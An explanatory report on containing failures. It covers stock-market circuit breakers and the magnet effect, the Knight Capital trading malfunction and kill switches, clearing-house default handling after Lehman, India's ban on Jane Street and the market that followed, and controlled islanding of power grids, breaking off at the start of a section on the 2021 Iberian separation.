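Investors had other reasons to sell. *China stocks tank, triggers circuit breaker* (Sweeney and Shen, 2016) reported that the first fall followed weak economic data. *Black debut as China markets suspend business after 7 per cent fall* (Xie and Yiu, 2016) reported that a ban on share sales by major shareholders was also due to expire that Friday. Anyone who expected those shareholders to sell had a reason to sell first, even without a circuit breaker.

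Jian, Zhu and colleagues, in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, looked for more direct evidence in second-by-second records of Chinese index futures. As the index fell towards a threshold, sudden price jumps became more likely, especially downward ones. Traders also demanded more liquidity, while the supply stayed about the same. However, the futures price was no more likely to fall from one moment to the next, and ordinary volatility did not rise.

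The researchers repeated the test for a period without the circuit breaker, when the index moved far enough that the rule would have halted trading. In that period, the index's distance from the would-be threshold had no significant effect on the probability of a jump. This is the best evidence that the rule itself contributed to the falls, but it comes from only four trading days with the rule, only two of which had halts. Jian and colleagues say that no major economic news arrived in those days, which is hard to reconcile with the reports of weak data on the Monday.

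They found stable volatility, but their measure leaves out sudden jumps, so the finding does not necessarily contradict the model of Chen and colleagues. More frequent downward jumps could make returns negatively skewed.

### The American halts of March 2020

In March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread, American market-wide circuit breakers halted trading four times in eight trading days. Each halt lasted 15 minutes and came at the first threshold, a 7 percent fall from the previous close.

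| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0 percent | −7.6 percent |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6 percent | −9.5 percent |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.2 percent | −12 percent |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8 percent | −5.2 percent |

The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group, made up of the exchanges, FINRA and advisers from large trading and investment firms, found no evidence of a magnet effect at 7 or 13 percent. It concluded that prices had found their own level, because the index kept falling after each halt and, on 11 March, fell 6.07 percent without reaching 7. These observations show that prices did not settle at the threshold, but they do not show how fast prices approached it. The group drew no conclusion about the 20 percent threshold, which the index has never reached.

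Three of the halts are poor tests because they came within six minutes of the 9:30 opening, after index futures had fallen to their overnight limit. On 16 March the halt began one second after the opening, before most shares in the index had completed an opening auction.

The halt on 18 March is a better test, because the index had been falling gradually for about two hours. Shortly before the halt, the number of shares available at the best prices was similar to January levels for most groups of securities. This is weak evidence that there was no panic, because in the 2010 crash orders close to the current price also remained for most of the afternoon while those further away disappeared.

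A study by the World Federation of Exchanges, announced in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the four halts. After trading resumed, selling pressure eased and trading costs fell on average. The federation has an interest in this result because its members run circuit breakers. By contrast, *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports higher volatility and wider spreads at first after trading resumed, but also more buying of the shares that had fallen hardest.

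By contrast, Kodres, in *Are Circuit Breakers Doing Their Job?*, thought that prices had fallen faster as they neared the 7 percent threshold and that a magnet effect was at work. She noted, however, that it was hard to know what would have happened without the rule.

Both observations could be correct. Dong, Chen and colleagues, in *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, examined nine halts in six countries that month. Price changes accelerated before the halts, but trading volume fell in most cases. If buyers wait for the halt, a few sales can move the price a long way, so price changes can accelerate without a rush to sell.

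### Brief pauses in single securities

Pauses in single securities are much more common than market-wide halts, so they provide more data. Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, studied 3,271 short volatility interruptions on two large European venues. Trading activity, aggressiveness and volatility all gradually declined near the threshold, whereas a magnet effect should have made trading faster and more aggressive. Before interruptions caused by falling prices, the price began to reverse. The results were the same whether there was more or less high-frequency trading.

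Research on price limits, which may let trading continue at the limit price, is more divided. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) describes a study by Arak and Cook in which Treasury bond futures tended to reverse direction near their limits, but it also describes evidence of a magnet effect in Korean shares. *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) attributes part of the disagreement to differences in exchange rules. Many early studies also used daily prices, which cannot show what traders did in the last minutes before prices reached a limit.

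### What makes a rush more likely

| Case | Halts | Thresholds | Behaviour near a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, October 1997 | 30 minutes, then the rest of the day | About 4.5 and 7.2 percent | Fast fall after the first halt |
| China, January 2016 | 15 minutes, then the rest of the day | 5 and 7 percent | Very fast fall after the first halt, and more price jumps |
| United States, March 2020 | 15 minutes at each of the first two thresholds | 7 and 13 percent, then 20 percent | Disputed |
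| European interruptions | A short pause in one security | Varied, some undisclosed | Trading slowed down |

The fastest falls came when a first halt had just ended and the next halt would close the market for the day. When trading resumed in China on 4 January, investors could sell again, but a further fall of only about 2 percentage points would close the market until Tuesday, so both p and L were high. In March 2020 the next threshold was about 6 points away and would have brought only another 15-minute halt.

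The American halts of 27 October 1997 resemble the Chinese ones. Trading resumed at 3:06 p.m. after the first halt, and 24 minutes later the Dow Jones index reached the second threshold, which closed the market for the day. The Working Group reports that some people at the time thought the low, closely spaced thresholds and the threat of closure may have added to the selling. Exchanges then moved the thresholds to 10, 20 and 30 percent. In 2016 an official advisory panel cited China when it recommended raising the first threshold, by then 7 percent, back to 10 percent. The one panel member who later joined the Working Group stopped supporting the increase after seeing the data from March 2020.

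Whether a threshold is tight depends on how much prices normally move. Hui Chen, one of the economists behind the model, told Vereckey that China should have set wider thresholds than the United States because its market is more volatile.

Being able to trade elsewhere reduces L. When only one share pauses, a trader can often limit the risk by selling an index future or a related share. The Chinese rule stopped shares, index futures and options together, which removed the main alternatives. But the American halts of 2020 also stopped all three, although futures trading continued for about a minute after each halt began. Access to other markets may help explain why Europe's pauses were calm, but it does not explain the difference between China and the United States.

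Knowledge of the threshold does not explain the difference between the two countries either, since traders in both knew the levels in advance. Clapham found the same slowdown whether or not the venue disclosed its limits. Knowing the level that triggers a short pause does not seem to be enough to start a rush.

These cases differ in many ways, so we cannot tell from them how much each feature matters. It would help to see how traders behave near a distant threshold that closes the market for the day, but there has been no such case under the American 20 percent rule.

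### Hidden thresholds and random lengths

One possible remedy is to keep the threshold secret, so that traders cannot tell when a halt is near. This spreads out the incentive to hurry without removing it. Suppose traders know only that the threshold lies somewhere between a 4 and a 6 percent fall, with every level equally likely. If the price has fallen x percent without a halt, the probability that the next tenth of a point triggers one is

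0.1/(6 − x)

Suppose the threshold for a halt is secret and equally likely to be anywhere between a fall of 4 percent and a fall of 6 percent. The chance that a further fall of a tenth of a point triggers the halt is then 5 percent when the market is down 4 percent, 10 percent when it is down 5 and 20 percent when it is down 5.5. If traders knew the threshold was 5 percent, the chance would be zero until the last tenth of a point. Secrecy removes this sudden jump, but it gives some traders a reason to sell earlier.

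Secrecy also makes a halt harder to prepare for, because firms can't rehearse a rule they don't know. In March 2020, exchanges had to stop trading in more than 9,000 securities and about 900,000 options series. Industry members of the Working Group said differences in market practices caused some uncertainty, which eased with experience. Secrecy also creates an unfair advantage, since anyone who learned a secret threshold could profit from it.

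Transparent rules can also distort prices. In *Breaking news*, Winkelmann and Yao (2026) studied halts in E-mini futures immediately after economic announcements. Prices around these halts often differed from what the news justified, mostly because they moved too far. Winkelmann and Yao argue that regulators have to weigh these distortions against the appeal of simple, transparent rules.

Another remedy is to make the length of the halt random. This stops traders from timing orders for the last second before trading resumes, but it does not necessarily discourage them from selling before the halt. A trader who must sell within 20 minutes of the start of a halt can safely wait if it always lasts 15 minutes. If it instead lasts between 5 and 25 minutes, with every length equally likely, there is a one-in-four chance that trading will resume too late, which is a reason to sell beforehand. Market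 makers also have to plan for the longest possible halt.

Other proposals try to make a halt less disruptive or harder to predict from the price alone. Sifat and Mohamad describe the economist Ananth Madhavan's suggestion to switch to periodic auctions instead of stopping trading. People could still sell during the disturbance, so they would have less reason to hurry, though they would have to wait for the next auction. The switch would depend on recent trading volume and spreads. In *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, Lera, Sornette and Ulmann (2019) propose a trigger based on volatility, after finding in their own model that the expectation of a halt can by itself pull the price towards a fixed threshold. Traders could still try to predict such a trigger, but a steady fall in prices would not necessarily set it off.

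Chen likewise recommends that regulators look for direct signs that a market has stopped working, instead of relying on the price level alone. He saw no obvious signs of this as the S&P 500 approached the threshold in March 2020, and thought the market would probably have been fine without the halts.

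## Removing one trading firm and settling what it leaves unfinished

When one trading firm malfunctions, an exchange can halt trading in the shares that firm trades, but this also stops everyone else from trading them. Stopping only the firm is a narrower remedy, but the firm's orders, positions and debts remain after its computers stop.

### What a stopped firm leaves behind

Suppose a market maker has bought $30 million of an exchange-traded fund and wants to sell $30 million of the securities the fund holds as a hedge. It has sold $20 million, and its orders to sell the other $10 million are waiting in the order book when somebody stops the firm.

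If the waiting orders stay in the book, nobody updates their prices, and faster traders can take advantage of them after sudden news. If somebody cancels them, $10 million of the fund remains unhedged, and a 3 percent fall in the market costs the firm $300,000. The firm must also still pay for the fund and deliver the shares it sold, because buyers and sellers usually exchange money and securities a day or more after they trade. Traders who relied on its quotes have to trade with someone else.

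Cancelling a firm's orders, blocking new ones and closing its positions are separate actions that can conflict. Closing a position requires new orders, so a complete block leaves the firm stuck with whatever it holds. A partial block would accept only orders that reduce the firm's risk, but these are hard to identify if the other half of a hedge is on another exchange.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

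Knight Capital was a broker and market maker that handled about 10 percent of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, handled about 1 percent of all such trading. On 1 August 2012 the router sent millions of unwanted orders in about 45 minutes. The fullest public account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

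The router split customers' orders, called parent orders, into smaller child orders that it sent to exchanges. For example, it might split a parent order for 500 shares into five child orders of 100. An old function called Power Peg counted the shares it had bought or sold and stopped once the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when a parent order was complete.

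In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors. It was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, and it reused the flag, a marker on an order, that had once activated Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When trading opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete.

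The 212 parent orders led to about 4 million trades, or nearly 19,000 each. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies that it had not meant to buy. In another 74 companies, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It eventually lost more than $460 million on these positions. The trades also affected other traders, since in 37 of these stocks Knight accounted for more than half of the trading volume while the price moved by more than 10 percent.

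Senior staff noticed the growing positions when the market opened. The unwanted trades went into an account with a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block orders. The monitoring screen did not show the limit and lagged when volume was high. Knight had no procedure for halting the router and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Its technicians therefore looked for the fault while the router kept trading.

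Technicians trying to fix the problem made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so Power Peg started on those servers too. Returning to an earlier version is a common way to reach a safe state, but here the earlier version was safe only if no order carried the flag. Disconnecting the whole router would have stopped the trading even if no one knew which server was at fault.

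That is easier to say afterwards. Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), an engineer's essay, warns against reading the SEC's order as a post-mortem. The SEC had to establish whether Knight had broken a rule, and its order does not explain what the technicians knew when they removed the new code or why removing it seemed sensible.

Knight's shares lost three quarters of their value in two days, according to KSL's *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch*. The following July, the company combined with GETCO, another trading firm.

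### Kill switches and limits on orders

Some of the controls that could have stopped Knight were already compulsory. The SEC had adopted its market access rule in November 2010, and most of it applied from July 2011. It requires brokers to block orders automatically if they would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, and to block orders that look mistaken or duplicated. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. The law firm WilmerHale, in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, advised other brokers to consider whether their controls were adequate.

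These limits work inside the broker, so they can fail along with the broker's other systems. A kill switch at the exchange provides a second barrier. It cancels a firm's unfilled orders and rejects new ones. Someone at the firm or the exchange can activate it, or it can trigger automatically when the firm's trading passes a set limit. Several American exchanges introduced kill switches in the years after Knight's losses. European rules in force since 2018 require exchanges and firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel a firm's unfilled orders immediately.

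A kill switch does not close positions. If someone had used one on Knight after five minutes, and the positions had grown at a steady rate, the firm would have held about $740 million of unwanted positions. That is far less than the actual $6.65 billion, but somebody would still have had to trade out of those positions.

Choosing the quantity that triggers the switch is also hard. It could be a firm's gross position, which adds what the firm has bought to what it has sold short, or its net position, which subtracts one from the other. Knight's gross position was $6.65 billion, but its net position was only about $350 million, less than the firm lost. The net figure was misleading because the purchases and short sales were in different companies and did not reliably offset each other.

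A limit on the gross position has the opposite fault. A firm that owns $1 billion of shares and has sold $1 billion of index futures against them may have very little at risk, yet its gross position is $2 billion. The stock exchange has even less information, since it has records of the shares but not of futures traded elsewhere.

Cutting off a firm that holds offsetting positions in two markets can create the risk that the kill switch is supposed to limit. Suppose the firm buys $5 million of shares a minute and sells the same amount of futures. If the stock exchange cuts it off and its futures program runs for another two minutes, the firm will have sold $10 million of futures with no shares to match. The firm can reduce this danger by programming each half of the strategy to stop when the other does. The exchange can also call the firm before cutting it off, but losses may grow during the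 delay if the firm's trading really is out of control.

A rough calculation shows how expensive. Knight's losses averaged about $10 million for each minute of trading, so a five-minute delay would cost about $51 million. Suppose that wrongly stopping a hedged firm would cost $2 million, and let q be the probability that the firm is out of control. It is better to stop the firm immediately when

51q > 2(1 − q)

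which means when q is above about 4 percent. The $2 million is an invented figure, and for a firm whose quotes many others depend on, the cost of a wrong stop could be much higher. If it were $50 million, the exchange would need to be about 50 percent sure.

### How a clearing house removes a member

Knight stayed in business long enough to deal with its own positions. When a firm goes bankrupt, somebody else has to deal with them, and in many markets a clearing house does.

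A clearing house stands between the two sides of a trade. If firm A sells to firm B, the clearing house buys from A and sells to B, so neither firm depends on the other's survival. Its own purchases and sales normally match exactly. If A fails, the clearing house still owes B everything it promised, but A can no longer meet its side of the trade. The clearing house can't cancel B's trade, because B may be using that trade to hedge something else. It has to find a new firm to take A's place.

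The clearing house prepares for this by collecting initial margin, a deposit from each member meant to cover the losses that could build up while the clearing house replaces that member. Members also pay into a shared default fund. Members whose positions have lost value make further payments, usually every day. Missing one of these is often the first clear sign of a default.

The removal then goes roughly as follows:

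1. The clearing house declares the member in default, stops accepting its new trades and takes control of its positions.
2. It moves the positions of the member's clients, with their collateral where possible, to other members. The clients have not failed and may want to keep their trades.
3. It hedges the member's own positions, so that further price changes cost as little as possible.
4. It auctions the hedged positions to the surviving members. If a position is losing money, the winning bidder may be the one that asks for the smallest payment to take it.
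5. It pays for any loss, first from the failed member's margin and then from that member's contribution to the default fund. After that it typically uses some of its own capital, and finally the other members' contributions.

Suppose it costs $150 million to hedge and auction the failed member's positions. That member left $100 million in margin and $20 million in the default fund, and the clearing house has set aside $10 million of its own. The other members pay the remaining $20 million out of their own contributions to the fund.

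Hedging comes before the auction because an auction takes time to organize. A clearing house that rushed to sell everything on the first day would probably get poor bids, and the forced sale could move prices against other members. Hedging the main risks is much faster and lets the clearing house wait. The shared fund gives surviving members a reason to bid sensibly, since a failed auction could cost them money. Some clearing houses strengthen this incentive by using the worst bidders' contributions first to cover losses.

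### Lehman's interest-rate swaps

The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on Monday 15 September 2008. Clearing houses soon knew that it would make no more margin payments. According to *The Lehman Case*, an account by their trade association, CCP Global, they declared Lehman in default and began to wind down its own positions while transferring client accounts to other members.

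The largest of these tasks was at LCH.Clearnet in London, whose SwapClear service cleared about half of the world's interest-rate swaps between banks. In a typical swap, one side pays a fixed rate of interest and the other pays a rate that changes with the market. Both rates apply to an agreed sum, the notional value, which neither side hands over. Lehman had 66,390 swaps at LCH.Clearnet with a total notional value of $9 trillion, according to LCH.Clearnet's *$9 trillion Lehman OTC interest rate swap default successfully resolved* (2008).

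The amount at risk was much smaller than $9 trillion. A change of 0.1 percentage points in interest rates changes the value of a five-year swap with a notional value of $100 million by roughly $500,000. A large dealer also has many swaps that pay fixed rates and many that receive them, and these partly cancel out. The clearing house could therefore hedge the portfolio's main risks without making a matching trade for each of the 66,390 swaps.

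On the day of the default, traders from member banks joined LCH.Clearnet's risk staff to do the hedging. The clearing house had chosen the traders in advance. They worked under strict confidentiality because a bank that knew what the clearing house needed to buy could have bought it first. Six members carried out the hedges, according to Global Custodian's *LCH.Clearnet Greatly Lowers Lehman Risk Exposure*. The group reviewed the remaining risk daily and added hedges as markets moved.

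The auctions began on 24 September and ended on 3 October. LCH.Clearnet divided the swaps into five portfolios, one for each currency, and members bid for them. The total cost was well within the margin Lehman had deposited, so the clearing house did not use the default fund. It took less than three weeks to replace one of the market's large participants during a financial crisis.

This account comes from LCH.Clearnet itself, which had an interest in presenting the result well, though the completed auctions and the untouched default fund are facts. Some conditions were also favourable. Swaps in major currencies are fairly standard, so the traders could find hedges and the bidders could value the portfolios. The surviving members also had enough spare capacity to take on those portfolios. If several large members had failed together, there would have been more swaps to auction and fewer banks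 to bid on them.

The procedure covered only cleared trades. A firm that had made a swap directly with Lehman had to claim what it was owed from the bankrupt bank and find its own replacement hedge.

### India's ban on Jane Street

India's market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), removed a firm that was still solvent. On 3 July 2025, it issued an order barring four companies belonging to the large American trading firm Jane Street from dealing in Indian securities. It also ordered the seizure of ₹48.4 billion, then about $567 million, in alleged illegal gains.

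SEBI alleged that Jane Street traded enough bank shares to move the Nifty Bank index on days when options on the index expired, and profited from much larger positions in those options. The National Stock Exchange of India reproduces the order in its circular *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025). According to the order, turnover in Nifty Bank options on 17 January 2024, converted into an equivalent amount of shares, was 353 times the turnover in the index's 12 shares. Jane Street denies manipulation and has described the trades as "basic index arbitrage", according to Business Recorder.

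The order barred Jane Street from starting new trades but gave it up to three months to close its open futures and options, or until they expired if that came sooner. It could also complete payment and delivery on trades it had already made. This protected the firms on the other side of its trades and avoided a forced sale on a single day.

The legal bar lasted only a few weeks. Jane Street deposited the money, and *BSE grows derivatives share despite market scrutiny* describes the firm as "briefly barred". But it had still not resumed trading in India by October 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026). A tribunal was hearing its appeal that month, as Business Standard's *SAT seeks details of documents Sebi shared with Jane Street beyond duty* (2026) reports. Because the firm stayed out for more than a year, it is possible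 to look for both immediate and lasting effects.

### Trading without Jane Street

At first, trading seemed to fall sharply. *Jane Street effect* (Thapliyal, 2025) reported that on NSE's first weekly expiry day after the order, the premiums that buyers paid for options were nearly 40 percent below that year's average for such days. Reuters' *India stock exchange derivative activity slips by a third* (2025) found a similar decline after two weeks, including one of 36.4 percent at the rival exchange BSE. An analyst at the broker Angel One attributed the decline to the loss of a primary liquidity provider.

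Yet Tiwari, in *F&O volumes hit 8-month high in July despite ban on Jane Street*, reports that average daily trading in futures and options rose 10 percent in July, to ₹381 trillion. Reuters counted the premiums buyers paid, while Tiwari's total appears to count the full value of the shares or index behind each contract.

Total premiums can fall sharply while notional value stays the same. Suppose traders buy 1,000 options, each on one unit of an index that stands at 25,000. The notional value is ₹25 million. If the average premium is ₹100, buyers pay ₹100,000 in total. If traders then expect a calmer market, the average premium might fall to ₹60. Buyers would pay 40 percent less for the same number of options, but the notional value would not change. Volatility was low after the ban, so part of the fall in premiums may have been unrelated to Jane Street.

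The timing raises further doubt. *SEBI’s Jane Street Ban Hits Options Market Turnover, Dampens Trader Sentiment*, by the broker 5paisa, gives NSE figures in which most of the fall came between 26 June and 3 July, before the ban. *XTX Markets Exits Indian Options Market Amid Jane Street Controversy* (Chaubey, 2025) reports that XTX, another large trading firm, closed its Indian index options business at about the same time, after 18 months of decline. On 31 July, NSE's options premiums jumped to about ₹900 billion, the highest total until then. An analyst quoted by Tiwari attributed this to high volatility, the expiry of weekly and monthly options on the same day, and some fast trading firms closing their positions.

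A series of rule changes makes it hard to compare 2025 with 2024, though they matter less for a comparison of June with July 2025, since most were already in force by then. From November 2024, SEBI limited each exchange to weekly options on one index, which ended weekly Nifty Bank options. It also raised the minimum size of contracts, required buyers to pay premiums upfront and ended a collateral discount on expiry days, according to Business Standard. Bhatnagar (2025), in *Jane Street scandal leaves desi traders cornered*, links lower volume in Nifty Bank contracts to the move from weekly to monthly expiry. In its study of the new rules, SEBI warned that the cause of any change in volume was difficult to establish.

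Trading recovered, with average daily options premiums rising 38 percent in the six months to March 2026, to about ₹817 billion, according to Angel One's *Active derivatives trader base drops to 87.5 lakh in FY26*. Outlook Money's *NSE index options premium turnover hits record high in March* reports that NSE's index options premiums set a record that month, during the war between the United States and Iran. The war may explain much of the increase, because option prices rise when investors expect large price moves, but the market still handled record premiums without Jane Street.

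It is less clear who took over its trading. Sahgal reports that individuals accounted for 41.1 percent of NSE's index options premiums in November 2025, up from 36 percent a year earlier. The share of firms trading with their own money slipped from 48.1 to 47.5 percent, so the share of everyone else, including foreign investors, fell from about 16 to about 11 percent. That fall is consistent with a large foreign firm leaving. Individuals gained share, but those who buy options do not necessarily provide the steady quotes that a market maker does.

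Individual traders lost less money after the ban, but this is weak evidence that Jane Street had been taking it from them. Their gross losses fell 26 percent in the year to March 2026, according to Business Today's *Proprietary traders' derivatives profits fall in FY26, says Sebi study* (2026). But the number of individuals trading also fell about 20 percent, so the average loss per person fell only about 8 percent, from roughly ₹100,000 to ₹92,000. Foreign investors' gross profits fell 55 percent, but Indian mutual funds' gross profits fell by almost as much.

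The evidence on volatility is thinner. BasisPoint Insight's *Expiry Day Turmoil Shows Jane Street Was Never the Only Problem* describes price swings on 31 July 2025 that closely resembled those of 17 January 2024, one of the days when, according to SEBI, Jane Street manipulated the market. Such swings can evidently happen without the firm, but one day is too little evidence to show how often. A later commentary, *Crushed Volatility*, argues that the volatility implied by option prices fell after July 2025. This measure reflects the volatility traders expect over the life of an option, so it can fall even if prices still swing sharply on some expiry days.

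None of these figures measures spreads, which would show most directly whether Jane Street's departure made trading more expensive. People may trade as much as before but at worse prices. A better test would compare spreads on the options that Jane Street traded most with spreads on similar options that it rarely traded, before and after 3 July. Low volatility and new rules would affect both groups, while the loss of Jane Street's quotes should mainly affect the first. SEBI and the exchanges could run this test because their records identify each firm's trades.

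## Splitting a power grid on purpose to contain a failure

When a power grid begins to fail, operators can split the failing part off from the rest, which is called controlled islanding. Nobody can take over the failing part, and operators may have only seconds to act, whereas LCH.Clearnet took almost three weeks to replace Lehman Brothers. Operators have to decide when to split the grid, where to cut it, and how to balance supply and demand inside each island.

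*Improved Spectral Clustering for Multi-Objective Controlled Islanding of Power Grid* (2017) describes controlled islanding as a last chance to keep at least part of a grid running. Islanding carries high risks because some islands may be unstable, and reconnecting them is slow and complicated.

### When to split

Generators on an alternating-current grid turn in step, but those in an area that exports power run at a slightly more advanced angle than those in an area that imports it. The power P that flows between the two areas is approximately

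P = (V²/X) sin δ

where V is the voltage, X is the opposition of the connecting lines to alternating current, and δ is the angle between the areas. The flow is greatest at 90 degrees. If the angle grows further, less power gets through, so the exporting generators speed up, the importing ones slow down, and the angle grows more. The two areas have then lost synchronism. Power swings back and forth between them, and they must separate quickly to avoid damage to equipment.

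Losing a line brings this point closer. If two identical lines connect the areas and δ is 30 degrees, losing one line doubles X. To carry the same power, sin δ must then rise from 0.5 to 1, so δ reaches 90 degrees.

A relay can detect when parts of a grid lose synchronism and automatically open the lines connecting them. This rarely splits a healthy grid, but it acts late. Splitting earlier leaves the resulting islands in better condition, but it may disconnect customers when the grid would have recovered anyway. *Slow Coherency Based Controlled Islanding in Large Power Systems* (Vittal, 2014) presents a method for choosing where to split the grid but calls the timing of the split "another big problem".

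Vittal's simulations of the western North American grid give a rough idea of how sure an operator should be. In one case, three lines between California and Oregon fail. Customers using 1,530 MW lose power if operators split the grid in time, compared with 7,500 MW if it breaks apart by itself. Let p be the probability that it would break apart, and assume that otherwise nobody would lose power. Splitting then reduces the expected loss when

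7,500p > 1,530

which means when p is above about 20 percent. Vittal's other three cases give thresholds between 18 and 20 percent. This counts only the demand that loses power at first, and ignores how long customers wait to get it back.

### Where to cut

A good boundary keeps generators that move together on the same side. After a disturbance, strongly linked generators speed up and slow down together, which engineers call coherency. Weakly linked groups swing against each other, and these swings are slower than those inside a group. The slow-coherency method uses a mathematical model of the grid to find the slow swings, then groups generators by how they take part in them.

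In a small example from Vittal, generators 1 and 3 serve as references. The slow motion of generator 2 is 0.96 times that of generator 1 plus 0.04 times that of generator 3. The weights are reversed for generator 4. Generators 1 and 2 therefore belong in one island, and 3 and 4 in another.

The next step is to choose which lines to open between the groups. Researchers usually look for the cut with the least power-flow disruption, which is the total flow on the opened lines regardless of direction. That cut can still leave the islands less balanced than another would. For example, opening one line that carries 300 MW into an island and another that carries 300 MW out disrupts 600 MW but leaves both islands balanced. Opening a single line that carries 200 MW disrupts less but leaves one island 200 MW short.

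The imbalance cannot exceed the disruption, so a cut that causes little disruption is also fairly well balanced. Another advantage, described in *Controlled Islanding via Weak Submodularity* (2018), is that the search becomes a minimum-cut problem, a standard problem in the mathematics of networks.

A computer can quickly find the smallest cut between two fixed groups. If there are three or more groups, or if each island must also be nearly balanced, no known method quickly finds the best cut for every large problem. There are about 6 × 10²⁹ ways to divide just 100 substations between two islands, and Davarikia and Znidi (2020), in *Constraint Clustering Based Islanding Scheme For Power Networks*, attribute the difficulty of finding a cut in real time to this huge number of possibilities. *A Hybrid Submodular Optimization Approach to Controlled Islanding with Post-Disturbance Stability Guarantees*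 (2023) adds the requirement that no line inside the new islands be overloaded. Each possible cut sends power along different routes, so a program has to recalculate the flows every time.

Practical programs therefore look for a good cut, not necessarily the best one. Vittal's program merges parallel lines, removes dead ends and treats each coherent group as a single point, so that no cut can divide the group. It then divides the much smaller network that remains. On a grid with more than 15,000 nodes, this took less than three seconds. In the California–Oregon case, splitting the grid into two islands required opening 15 lines, and splitting it into five required opening 34.

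### What happens inside an island

An island that was importing power has a shortage as soon as it separates, and its frequency falls at the rate

df/dt = f₀ × ΔP / (2H)

Here f₀ is the normal frequency and ΔP is the shortage as a share of the island's generation. H, the inertia constant, is how many seconds the energy stored in the rotating machines could replace that generation. The 2 appears because rotational energy is proportional to the square of speed, so a machine that loses 1 percent of its speed loses about 2 percent of its energy.

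With a 20 percent shortage, an inertia constant H of 4 seconds and a normal frequency of 50 hertz, the frequency falls by 50 × 0.2 / (2 × 4) = 1.25 hertz per second. It reaches 49 hertz in 0.8 seconds, too fast for a person to respond, so load shedding has to be automatic.

Relays usually shed load in stages because they do not measure how large the shortage is. For example, in an island with 1,000 MW of generation and 1,200 MW of demand, relays might disconnect 100 MW at each of three thresholds (49, 48.5 and 48 hertz), with each disconnection taking 0.2 seconds.

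| Time after the split | Event | Frequency | Shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The island forms | 50 hertz | 200 MW |
| 0.8 seconds | Frequency reaches the 49-hertz threshold | 49 hertz | 200 MW |
| 1.0 seconds | 100 MW of demand disconnects | 48.75 hertz | 100 MW |
| 1.4 seconds | Frequency reaches the 48.5-hertz threshold | 48.5 hertz | 100 MW |
| 1.6 seconds | Another 100 MW disconnects | About 48.4 hertz | None |

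The last 100 MW stays connected. If the relays had shed all 300 MW at 49 hertz, the island would have had a surplus.

Disconnecting customers in stages works only if the frequency falls slowly enough. If the shortage were as large as the island's generation, the frequency would fall by 6.25 hertz per second and pass all three thresholds before the relays disconnected anyone.

In a faster method, a relay measures how quickly the frequency is falling, uses the equation to calculate the shortage, and sheds a matching amount of load at once. This requires a good estimate of H, which changes during the day as power stations start and stop. The equation also describes only the first moments after a split, because it leaves out the rise in generator output and the slight drop in demand as the frequency falls.

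### A simulation of the August 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, a failure in Ohio spread to Michigan, Ontario and New York and caused the largest blackout in North American history. *Slow-Coherency-Based Controlled Islanding* (Yang, Vittal and Heydt, 2006) simulates what would have happened if operators had cut off the area where the failure began from the rest of the grid.

The researchers used a model of the eastern grid with about 30,000 nodes and 5,000 generators. They first removed the equipment that had already failed that afternoon. The method then identified the entire area of FirstEnergy, the utility that serves Cleveland, as one of the coherent groups. Vittal's later presentation gives the details.

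In the real event, a medium-sized line sagged into a tree and disconnected. About two seconds later, this overloaded a much larger line, Sammis–Star, which disconnected and started the cascade. In the simulation, operators opened 20 lines around Cleveland after the first line disconnected, isolating the area as an island. The island had 6,259 MW of generation and 8,309 MW of demand, a shortage equal to a third of its generation. Relays that responded to how fast the frequency was falling shed 1,911 MW, or 23 percent of demand. Sammis–Star stayed in service, and the cascade never began.

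But the split may not have been necessary. Yang and colleagues also simulated load shedding without a split, following a suggestion in the official US-Canadian report on the blackout. Splitting the grid reduced the flows on lines more, but the two methods had similar effects on voltage and on the angles between generators. Vittal quotes the official report's estimate that disconnecting 1,500 MW of load around Cleveland and Akron would have reduced the current from 120 to 101 percent of the limit. The simulated island had to shed about 400 MW more than that.

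A simulation can show that a cut at the right moment would have worked, but not that operators would have recognized that moment. They would have had only about two seconds. Vittal's program took up to three seconds for a grid half the size, so the cut would have had to be prepared beforehand. All 20 lines would also have had to open on command. And a model includes only the equipment settings its builders know about.

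### Iberia, 24 July 2021

ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe Synchronous Area Separation on 24 July 2021* (2021) describes in detail a separation with a fairly good outcome that began with a wildfire in southern France. The fire was close to two parallel lines that carried power towards Spain, but nobody had told the French grid operator about it, so the operator's N-1 checks treated the loss of both lines as unlikely.

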